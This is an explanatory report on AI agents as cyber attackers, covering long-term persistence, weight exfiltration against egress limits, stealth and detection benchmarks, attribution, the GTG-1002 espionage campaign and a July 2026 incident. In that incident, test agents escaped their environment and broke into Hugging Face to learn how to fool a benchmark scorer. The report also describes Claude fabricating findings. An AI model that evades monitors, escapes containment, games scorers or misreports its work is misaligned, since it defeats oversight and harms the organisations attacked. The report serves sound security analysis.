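The judgement applies much less to the organisations that a state would find hardest to enter. A defence ministry may have staff who investigate alerts around the clock, recent updates and all of Windows' protections switched on. Zero Energy lacked each of these, so its result does not measure how the ministry's best-guarded systems would fare. It is still a reason for the ministry to check whether its rules are followed everywhere, because a neglected office network there may be easier to cross than AISI's range was.

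There is even less evidence about sites built to something like Security Level 5. Agents in a range move through existing network connections, and such a site has few. An attacker might need a flaw in the equipment that separates its networks, a compromised supplier or an insider, and Zero Energy tested none of these.

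## What do public results show about staying for months and removing data?

Public tests of AI agents usually last hours or days, while spies often stay in a network for months or years, so the tests give little evidence about long stays. Most tests also end once the agent gains control of a system or reads one secret. That covers most of the job for an attacker who wants a password, but one who wants a very large file, such as an AI model's weights, still faces the major obstacle of getting it out of the network.

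### How long real intruders stay

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, is an extreme example of long-term access. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint advisory with the NSA, the FBI and other agencies, describes signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Most of the victims provided communications, energy, transport or water services.

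Once the group had working accounts, it did very little with them. It returned over the years to check its access still worked and to take fresh copies of the victims' password databases. At one organisation, it probably copied these databases from three login servers within four years. CISA also suspects that the group sometimes avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a login would have looked odd.

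The American agencies concluded, however, that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis rather than doing ordinary spying, so it had less reason to take documents and more reason to wait. Some victims were also small organisations with limited security, and staying inside a small water company for five years is weaker evidence of skill than staying inside a defence ministry for that long.

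*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers many more cases, all investigated by Google's Mandiant. It reports that intruders in the 2025 investigations went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. The time unnoticed reached nearly 400 days in intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers plant on network equipment.

| Test or intrusion | Length |
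|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy | 15.4 hours |
| Median for all intrusions, 2025 | 14 days |
| Median for espionage, 2025 | 122 days |
| SolarWinds campaign | 9 months |
| Some BRICKSTORM intrusions | Nearly 400 days |
| Volt Typhoon at some victims | At least 5 years |

The 14-day figure is a poor guide to how long spies stay in a network because it includes criminals who lock a victim's files and then announce themselves to demand money. The 122-day figure covers only espionage that someone eventually noticed, so the true median is probably longer. Even 122 days is 190 times the length of the Zero Energy run.

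### Surviving repairs and knowing when to wait

Organisations replace laptops, install updates and move services to new suppliers even when they don't suspect an intruder. When an employee leaves, the IT department closes the account, which locks out any intruder who relied on it. To stay for years, an intruder has to notice such changes and have another way back in, but each extra way in is something else a defender can find.

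It is harder to survive a clean-up by people who know they have an intruder. According to Kutscher, BRICKSTORM routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up work. It sits on devices such as routers, which usually lack the monitoring software that companies put on ordinary computers. Mandiant attributes much of the rise in its overall median to long stays of this kind.

Evidence also disappears during a long stay, because many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. If they discover an intruder after 400 days, the record of the break-in has been gone for about 310 days, and they may never learn how the intruder got in or which other machines to clean.

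An intruder also has to know when to do nothing. Each login to check that a backdoor still works leaves a trace. If the victim has just hired investigators, the best choice may be to stay silent for months and risk losing access.

CyberPersistBench, the persistence benchmark by Chen and colleagues, measures only the technical part of this work. Its disruptions come in quick succession and nobody investigates, so an agent gains nothing by waiting.

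A test of patience would need a different design. Testers could give an agent a foothold, show it signs of an investigation, and score whether it stops. They could also simulate six months in a day by moving a clock forward and giving the agent a new batch of logs, repairs and staff changes for each week. The defenders would be less realistic, but the test would measure whether the agent can hold back.

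Short tests don't prove that agents can't stay in a network for months, either. An agent doesn't have to run the whole time, because its operators could start it once a week, give it notes from the previous session and shut it down again. Human teams also work in sessions and hand over to colleagues.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a well-known measure of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It estimates how long each task in a large set takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

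*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach 167 hours, or one month of full-time human work, around September 2027.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can act on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A forecast of month-long horizons therefore does not mean that AI agents will soon be able to stay in a network for a month.

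The amount of work in a campaign can also differ greatly from how long it lasts. An intruder who spends ten minutes a month checking a backdoor does only ten hours of work in five years. Although that is well below 27 hours, no 27-hour task tests whether the intruder can go five years without a mistake.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If the monthly checks were separate, they would count as a ten-minute task done 60 times. In a real network the checks depend on each other, because an analyst may find a careless login from March in June.

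Long stays therefore require much higher reliability than a 50% horizon measures. In a made-up example, suppose an agent checks its access every week and has a 99% chance each time of avoiding a mistake that gives it away. Its chance of lasting five years is about 7%. At 99.9% per check, that chance rises to 77%.

Public benchmarks are poor at measuring such differences. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. METR also called it "fraught" to speculate about what horizons of months or years would mean. All of its tasks were self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people.

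The 27-hour figure is imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum writer's reanalysis, found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time moved by less than 10%.

It is also risky to assume that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For these systems, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

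The METR tasks that are harder to check may be more relevant to a patient intruder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models came closer to the required standard. According to the article, the training method behind recent coding gains is harder to apply when success takes a long time to confirm.

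Confirmation is slow for an intruder trying to stay hidden, who may not learn for months whether a decision to wait was right. But designing an evaluation is very different from managing a backdoor, so evidence from evaluation design is only a hint that models may be weak at staying hidden.

### Why most tests stop before the data leaves

Testers have practical reasons for ending a test once the AI controls a system or finds a single secret. A program can check a secret value like the one in Zero Energy, and the testers don't have to fill a simulated company with believable documents.

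AISI ran its test without internet access, which stops the agent from attacking outsiders but also stops it from sending stolen data out over the internet. The agent instead passes the secret value to the testers through a connection they set up. A real attacker has to create its own connection and keep the defender from noticing it.

Adding a file transfer to a range would be easy but would show little by itself, since any computer can copy a file. Removing data becomes difficult when the network restricts outgoing traffic and somebody investigates anything unusual. A useful test would need both conditions, along with enough ordinary traffic to make the theft hard to spot.

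### How long 2 terabytes take

The minimum transfer time is the file size divided by the connection speed. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second, or about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

The table compares this with smaller thefts. The sizes are examples.

| Data | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
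|---|---|---|---|
| A secret key | 4 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | 0.03 seconds |
| 10,000 pages of plain text | 30 megabytes | 2.4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| A large mailbox | 5 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 11 hours |
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |

A smaller model would take proportionally less time to transfer. Pausing or staying well below the permitted speed would make any of these transfers take longer.

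An attacker could remove the weights over a weekend at the higher speed, but at the lower speed the theft would take longer than the median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's data. An intruder caught after 122 days would have about two-thirds of the file, and a model missing a third of its weights would probably be of little use. An intruder who stayed undetected as long as some of those using BRICKSTORM would have time to take the whole file.

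The delay could also make the stolen model less valuable. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, as in AISI's comparison, a free model might be almost as good as the stolen one by the time a thief had spent six months removing it.

### How outbound limits help detection

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes "egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold the company's model weights. Anthropic called the controls preliminary and did not publish the permitted speeds.

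The limits rely on the weights' large size. Sending the weights out quickly causes a jump in outgoing traffic, which Anthropic says its security systems can detect and block, so a thief would have to send them slowly and remain unnoticed for longer. Anthropic aims to set the limits low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of the rest of the company's network.

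The extra time could make detection much more likely. For example, if a defender has a 1% chance of noticing the transfer on any given day, a 44-hour transfer has about a 2% chance of being noticed, and a 185-day transfer has about an 84% chance. If nobody looks at the traffic, both chances are zero, and the limit only delays the theft.

A limit on outgoing data has to leave room for legitimate traffic. A computer that runs a model for customers holds the weights and must also send out answers. If 10,000 customers each receive 200 bytes of text a second, the answers alone need 16 megabits a second. A thief who could use that much capacity could remove 2 terabytes in less than 12 days. A company can set much tighter limits on systems that store weights without serving customers.

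The limits also have to apply to all outgoing connections combined and run on equipment that the intruder doesn't control. They don't stop an insider who copies the weights onto a portable drive. Anthropic's two-party control addresses part of that problem by requiring any employee who needs access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.

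Anthropic did not claim these measures were enough against the attackers discussed here. It designed the 2025 standard for threats such as criminal groups, corporate spies and untargeted state activity, and explicitly excluded state programmes that target the company specifically. It also said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

No AI agent in the Zero Energy test had to get past a limit like this, so the agents' control of the research domain is weak evidence that they could steal a large model from a company that restricts and monitors its outgoing traffic.

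### Small secrets

Limits on outbound traffic offer almost no protection for small secrets. Even at 1 megabit a second, an intruder can send out a secret key in a fraction of a second and hide it in ordinary-looking traffic. The valuable part of an AI company's research may also be small, since a description of a new training method might fit on a few pages.

Kutscher describes attackers who broke into software suppliers, stole keys and access tokens (small pieces of data that let one program log in to another), and used them to take large amounts of data from the suppliers' customers. Defenders have the best chance of stopping this if they protect the keys and tokens from theft or notice when someone uses them from an unfamiliar place.

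The public tests cover more of the work involved in thefts like these. An agent that retrieves an administrator's secret value in a cyber range has done something close to stealing a password. But it has not shown that it can pick out an important document among thousands, because the testers told it what to look for.

Some small secrets also go out of date. Volt Typhoon repeatedly took new copies of password databases, which CISA interprets as a way to make sure its accounts remained valid. A spy who wants a government's current plans has the same problem and must either stay in the network or break in again. Stealing a research idea may take only one successful visit, so an agent that can work for a single night without being stopped could be enough.

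## Has anyone measured whether AI attackers can avoid being noticed?

A few public tests measure parts of this. The AI agents in them were mostly noisy, even in a test where they were told to be stealthy. There is much less evidence on whether a defender who sees an agent at work would recognise an attack, and nobody appears to have tested whether investigators could trace an attack to the state behind it.

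### Three senses of going unnoticed

The victim's monitoring software may not flag an attack. The attacker's activity may also be visible without anyone recognising it as hostile. And a victim who knows about an attack may still be unable to say who ordered it.

The Justice Department noticed some of the SolarWinds attackers' traffic months before anyone recognised the attack, and the United States and Britain eventually named Russia's SVR as the sponsor.

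Public tests mostly measure whether an attack sets off alarms, or use a proxy for this. Tests with live AI defenders also partly test whether the attack is recognized, since the defender has to decide what an alert means. The only evidence on tracing an attack to its sponsor is a comparison of AI agents' methods with those of known state groups.

### How StealthBench scores an agent

StealthBench, published in July 2026, is the most direct attempt to measure stealth. Dawson and Wood started with 11 mistakes that AI agents had made in real bug-bounty work. In one, an agent found a secret key and sent it back to the target, and the server logged it. They turned these mistakes into 14 tasks, each with a flaw that an agent can demonstrate carefully or carelessly.

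They planned 560 runs, five for each of eight models on each task. After technical failures they ran extra rounds and kept all the valid results, so they scored 771 runs. Three AI judges read the full record of each run and the task's rules on what counts as a failure. Each judge passed or failed the run and gave it a stealth score from 0 to 1, and the majority decided whether it passed.

The benchmark has three main measures:

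- The safe success rate is the share of all valid runs in which the agent solves the task and the judges pass it.
- The reckless solve rate is the share of all valid runs in which the agent solves the task but the judges fail it.
- Stealth@Solve is the average stealth score, counting only the runs in which the agent solved the task.

Suppose an agent solves its task in six of ten runs, and the judges pass four of those six. Its safe success rate is 40% and its reckless solve rate is 20%. If the six solved runs have stealth scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, its Stealth@Solve is 0.7.

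| Model | Valid runs | Solved | Safe success rate | Reckless solve rate | Stealth@Solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 81% | 53.8% | 27.4% | 0.656 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 92% | 52.5% | 39.4% | 0.578 |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 87% | 50.4% | 36.1% | 0.558 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 112 | 65% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 0.611 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70 | 47% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 0.822 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 59% | 35.7% | 22.9% | 0.601 |
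| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 64% | 34.8% | 29.0% | 0.540 |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 115 | 41% | 34.8% | 6.1% | 0.843 |

No model had a safe success rate above 54%, but that rate depends on both stealth and hacking skill. Claude Opus 4.8 was reckless in 27% of its runs and failed to solve the task in another 19%. Across all models, the judges passed 338 of the 527 solved runs, or 64%.

Stealth@Solve avoids this problem, but its scores can depend on which tasks a model solves. Trinity has the best score but solved only 41% of its runs. It may have solved mainly the tasks that are easy to do discreetly, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it would behave on the others.

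Every run on one task was a safe success, but no model had a safe success on four others. Agents solved one of those four in 70% of runs, but the judges failed all of these solved runs because the agents used a listening service that could identify its operator or stay in place afterwards.

The mix of tasks also affects how the models compare. Dawson and Wood argue that unequal numbers of runs don't bias the comparison, because each rate uses the model's own total. But Claude Opus 4.8 had ten valid runs on each of the tasks it did well on and only five to nine on the rest. If every task counted equally, its safe success rate would fall to 45% while Nemotron's would stay at 40%, reducing Claude's lead from 14 percentage points to five.

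GPT-5.6 Sol's low score probably understates what the model can do, because Dawson and Wood had to turn off its reasoning to make it work with their tools.

### Would a real defender agree with the judges?

StealthBench told its agents to look for security problems and demonstrate any flaw they found. It did not mention stealth, because Dawson and Wood wanted to observe the models' natural behaviour. The scores therefore show how careless agents are by default, which is useful to a company that uses one to test its website. An intelligence service would tell its agent to be discreet. The evaluation cost about $345, so repeating it with that instruction would be cheap and would show how much the scores improve.

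All three judges agreed on 88% of runs. But Dawson and Wood acknowledge that this agreement does not show the verdicts are accurate, and they have not yet compared them with those of human experts. The judges are also among the eight models tested. There is no obvious sign of bias towards their own runs, since one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, tied for last place, but all three could miss the same things.

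A more basic problem is that the judges see every command the agent gave, while a real defender sees only what the monitoring software records. The judges may therefore fail a run that no defender would have noticed, or pass one that a defender would have caught. In one task, agents had to prove that an ordinary account could change a list of users. GPT-5.6 Sol altered the existing users, then deleted all five, and scored 0. Trinity created one harmless test user and scored 1. Trinity did far less damage, but defenders look for unexplained new accounts.

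As this case suggests, StealthBench partly measures professional conduct. A tester with permission should avoid damaging the client's data and leave other people's accounts alone. A spy has reasons to follow similar rules but would care more about whether the victim notices.

The 11 source incidents are also a small sample, and two of the benchmark's six categories of mistake are each based on a single incident. Dawson and Wood chose incidents because they contained mistakes, so the sample can't show how often agents make such mistakes in real work.

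### Irregular's evasion score

Irregular's evasion challenges come closer to measuring whether an agent sets off alarms because, unlike StealthBench, they make avoiding detection part of the task. Irregular says an AI system must complete them without being detected by monitoring systems, such as the security software on a company's computers.

Irregular reported in September that GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on these challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%. The gap was larger on finding and exploiting flaws, where Astra averaged 100% and Sol 85%, and largest on Irregular's ten long attack scenarios, where Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%.

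There is too little evasion data to establish that AI models are becoming much better at breaking in but no better at hiding. Irregular used only 22 short challenges across three areas and did not say how many involved evasion. Astra solved 20 of them at least once and averaged 100% in the two areas other than evasion, so both challenges it never solved must have been evasion tasks.

If there were six evasion tasks and Astra could never solve two of them, its score could not exceed 67%. Astra could also have made progress on the two hardest tasks without raising its score, if it finished neither. With six tasks and ten attempts at each, two equally skilled models could easily score 12 percentage points apart by chance, so a real improvement of that size could go undetected.

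The result does show that Astra was far from reliable at evasion in September, even when the task required it. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* also warns that tests of isolated skills are not enough to capture real attacks, which chain many tasks together. An attacker has to avoid detection throughout that chain.

### From automatic filters to live defenders

An earlier benchmark, *PACEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), had no defenders, but it put three web applications with known flaws behind up-to-date firewalls, which filter out requests that look like attacks. Seven models had five attempts at each application, and none got past a firewall. Liu and colleagues concluded that AI could not yet defeat standard defences.

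That conclusion is out of date. The best model PACEbench tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 both Astra models took over AISI's Zero Energy network despite its automatic protection, though nobody was responding to alerts. PACEbench also measured whether an agent could get past a filter, which is different from going unnoticed. An agent could earn full marks for one success even if its many failed attempts had filled the firewall's logs with warnings.

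*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) added AI defenders that read alerts and responded during the attack. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, was told to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model made for use on an organisation's own computers. The defender had administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start. The table shows the results on two simulated networks, one modelled on a technology company and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency.

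| Network | Defender | Attacker first noticed | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | – | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | After about 2 hours | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | After about 20 minutes | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare and government | Claude Opus 4.6 | After 32 minutes | 0 of 15 |
| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | Never | 0 of 15 |

The attacker was easy to notice despite its instructions. It scanned the networks and guessed passwords thousands of times, producing 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes on the healthcare and government network. The defender there blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block and failed.

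Noticing the attacker early did not always help. On the company network, alias2-mini spotted the attacker much sooner than Claude Opus 4.6, but it did not change the existing passwords and later locked itself out of its own machine. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the passwords and increased the time the attacker needed from about four hours to 12. It still lost because it had left the default passwords on the monitoring system, where the attacker found a record of the new passwords.

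The zeros on the healthcare and government network may also be partly due to a strong network and a short test. The two defended runs lasted about seven and five hours. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take over that network, and it took over only three machines in its first four-hour session.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 more runs on the same two networks with the same attacking model. Defenders noticed the attacker in 13 of them, after between eight minutes and about two hours. The attacker was never noticed in three runs according to the paper's text, but in four according to its table of detection times. The remaining three runs have no detection time, for example because the defender's session had already ended.

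All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, and none of the ten on the other network did. The quickest detection came at eight minutes, but the attacker in that run still took over every machine. Balassone and colleagues found that changing the factory-set passwords before the attack protected the company network better than detecting the intruder quickly.

The runs also give some evidence about whether defenders would recognize an attack. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agents took over the defenders' own management software and sent commands through it. Those commands looked like ordinary administration, even though the same agents had been noisy elsewhere. The agents could do this because the software still had known passwords, so the result may not apply to a better-run network.

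### Can investigators tell who sent the agent?

Investigators often compare an attacker's methods with those of known groups. Balassone and colleagues studied whether AI agents would undermine such comparisons. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five state-sponsored groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean), using descriptions from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. On the company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques the researchers observed also appeared in the official profile of the group the agent was imitating.

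Balassone and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their claim that almost anyone with a suitable model could now pass for a state group. When the agents imitated one of the Russian groups, 71% of the techniques they used appeared in that group's profile, but almost as many might appear in another group's, because many groups share techniques. The researchers did not ask any analysts to identify the attackers. They also found that all five imitations began the same way, and they describe the agents' traces as too generic to tell one group from another.

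If many attackers use the same few models, they could leave similar traces, making their methods less useful for identifying them. But investigators also have other clues, such as the reused backdoor and internet address by which analysts recognised an attacker in the Lockheed Martin case. A test on a simulated network has no real sponsor, rented servers or earlier victims for investigators to connect, so it can't show whether a government would identify the state behind an attack.

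AI companies may have records of what a customer asked a model to do, which could provide new clues. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that attackers are already dividing their work among several models and companies, which leaves each company with records of only part of it. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no such records with an AI company.

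### Noisy by nature, or never taught to be quiet?

One explanation for the noise is that AI agents are bad at stealth. The best evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6 stayed noisy in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* even when instructed not to be. Astra's 52% on tasks that required evasion also supports this explanation. Dawson and Wood report that agents in real bug-bounty work made stealth mistakes even when told to avoid them, but they give no figures.

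The other explanation is that nobody has trained the agents to avoid detection. Dawson and Wood suggest that training rewards a model for finding a flaw but seldom penalises it for the traces it leaves. Their benchmark doesn't test this hypothesis.

Dawson and Wood examined eight reckless runs in which the agents had written down their reasoning. Several agents identified a limit on repeated requests as a defence but treated it as an obstacle to overcome. One kept writing that it should be careful, meaning that it should save its remaining requests. Another kept testing after it had already solved the task harmlessly. They picked these runs as illustrations, so the runs can't show how common this behaviour is. The test software may have made the behaviour worse, because it cut off every command after 30 seconds while some limits required a 60-second wait.

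These examples suggest that the agents had some knowledge of defences but were not trying to stay hidden. That fits the second explanation better, and if it is right, training could change the behaviour. The differences between models are also evidence against noise being unavoidable. The judges passed about 85% of the runs that Trinity and Nemotron solved, compared with 55% of those that GPT-5.6 Sol solved.

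Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect future attacking agents to vary their behaviour and blend in with the legitimate AI agents that companies already use. But they say knowledge of how attacking agents behave is "almost entirely lacking".

The tested agents were noisy by default, and instructions alone did not fix this in Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models are far better at hacking than Opus 4.6. No public test covers an agent trained for stealth, and a state that trained one would have little reason to publish the results. The noise in public tests is therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded intelligence service could achieve.

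### Why a stealth score belongs to one defender

Whether an attacker goes unnoticed depends on what the victim records, who looks at those records and what else is happening on the network. This makes stealth harder to test than an exploit, which anyone with a copy of the right version of a program can check.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes tests of AI agents on a copy of AISI's own systems, in which detection depended on the monitoring used. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other accounts' access rights.

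Detection also depends on where the defender looks. On the healthcare and government network, the defender, alias2-mini, never noticed the attacker because it was monitoring the internal machines while the whole attack took place on the outward-facing ones. That result reflects the defender's mistake more than the attacker's stealth.

The number and placement of defenders can change the result. In another experiment in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated network of 30 machines and captured 20 of 30 flags when nobody defended it. With an AI defender on one machine, it captured between 18 and 21. With an AI defender that controlled all the machines, it captured none. But that defender won by blocking so many connections that every server became unreachable, which a company with staff and customers could not do.

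Simulated networks also lack the ordinary activity that makes real attacks hard to spot. Almost any scan stands out on a network without users. A large organisation may run its own scans every month and receive more alerts than its staff can read, so an agent that is detected in a simulation might go unnoticed there. But an experienced analyst who knows the network might catch something an AI defender would miss.

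Real detections can depend on a single clue. AISI discovered its runaway test agents in July, about three days after their unsanctioned activity began, because its security team saw unusual data transfers. An organisation that did not monitor outgoing data might have taken longer. An organisation can only find out how visible an AI attacker would be on its own network by running one there, with its usual monitoring on and without telling its analysts the date.

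## What do real intrusions by AI agents add to the test results?

In two well-documented intrusions, AI agents did most of the technical work of breaking into real organisations and taking data out. People chose the targets and approved the important steps in a 2025 spying campaign, while no one directed the agents in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Both cases involved live networks, with the passwords, staff and mistakes that simulated ones lack, but they are not good evidence of whether agents can stay hidden for months or break into the best-guarded sites.

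### The GTG-1002 spying campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

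The operators built a program that divided each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. They claimed to work for security companies and to be doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, writing exploits and trying stolen passwords.

People chose the targets and decided when to move from scanning to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take and keep. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In an example of a database theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes.

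During the thefts, Claude searched databases and sorted what it found by its value to a spy, which cyber ranges seldom test. But Anthropic gives no measure of how well Claude sorted the data, and Claude made serious errors in its other work. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because the operators had to check the results.

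The group relied mostly on ordinary, free programs made for authorised security testing, including network scanners and password crackers, and its own code mainly connected them to Claude. If Anthropic is right, a state ran the campaign, but nothing the report describes required the rare exploits or decades-old access that RAND associates with the most capable operations.

### Objections to Anthropic's account

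Some security researchers were sceptical. In comments that Ars Technica published in November 2025, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much cooperation from models that other users find obstructive and unreliable. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new.

Anthropic's report partly answers both points. It explains that Claude cooperated because the operators disguised the work, and it describes how Claude was unreliable. It agrees that the tools were familiar, and argues that this is the worrying part because less skilled groups could copy the method.

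Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's report. It contains no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or samples of code, that other organisations could look for in their own records. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some people outside the company may have seen more. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists the techniques used, but it takes nearly all of them from Anthropic's report, so it does not independently confirm the report. It is also more cautious than Anthropic about the group's connection to China, which it calls "likely".

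The 80 to 90% figure is an estimate based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. Anthropic notes that Claude sometimes performed several operations a second, faster than a person could type them. But ordinary scanning programs are also faster than people, so the speed shows that the work was automated, not that it needed much intelligence.

Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. If the operators spent weeks studying targets or checking Claude's results elsewhere, the estimate would leave out that work. In the two examples above, people did only about 3 to 5% of the work by time, assuming the shorter reviews went with the shorter tasks. Twenty minutes is not long to check six hours of work by an agent that invents results. Either the checks were superficial or the operators did some of them where Anthropic couldn't see.

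The number of targets is useful because incident reports often leave out how many attempts failed. If "a handful" means four or five, the group got into about one target in six or seven. But Anthropic was banning accounts during its ten-day investigation, and more attempts might have succeeded otherwise.

### Five days in July

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark, without the safeguards that customers face, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

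The agents chose Hugging Face as a target themselves, after working out that it might hold material about the benchmark. OpenAI's technical report concludes that they were looking for solutions to the test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, studied the agents' records at OpenAI's request and concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 700 agents took part and shared discoveries on an improvised message board.

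Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, gives the count for each day.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base outside it |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and moving between its systems |
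| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and private code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Removing data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

The episode lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). The count of their actions is a minimum. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it reconstructed those actions from logs on an outside machine the agents had used as a base.

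On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and passed them to the other agents. The next day, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's computers automatically process what users upload, and processing this dataset exposed internal credentials and some of the company's code. A second flaw then let the agents run commands.

The agents had administrator-level access to several clusters, groups of machines that the company manages together, less than 13 hours after first running a command on one machine. The biggest step came from a stolen credential for a shared account, which had full control of several clusters because of an old configuration mistake.

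According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 machines or processes in Hugging Face's dataset service. They also gained full control of at least one underlying server and joined Hugging Face's private network. According to noze, they could reach 181 devices through that network.

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and the similar CyberGym benchmark. OpenAI reports that the agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's own private code repositories and obtained credentials for several of its internal services.

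One of the files the agents took was 731 megabytes, which would take about a minute to send at 100 megabits a second. The 2 terabytes of model weights in the earlier example are about 2,700 times as large, so this theft is weak evidence that the agents could steal that much data.

The agents could also alter some of Hugging Face's source code. One proposed a change to a private program and triggered the automatic checks that run on new code, but the change never reached a release. The SolarWinds attackers used similar access to a supplier's software to reach thousands of its customers.

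### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a system that uses AI to sort security alerts and connect related ones with detecting it. But according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools had raised alerts that did not receive a high enough priority, and nobody connected them while the attack was spreading. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the alerts late.

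The busiest part of the attack fell on a weekend. On Monday 13 July, Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' network access. The team then fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI still did not know that its models were involved. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its research systems. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account that the agents had been using for storage on another company's platform. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it already had (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

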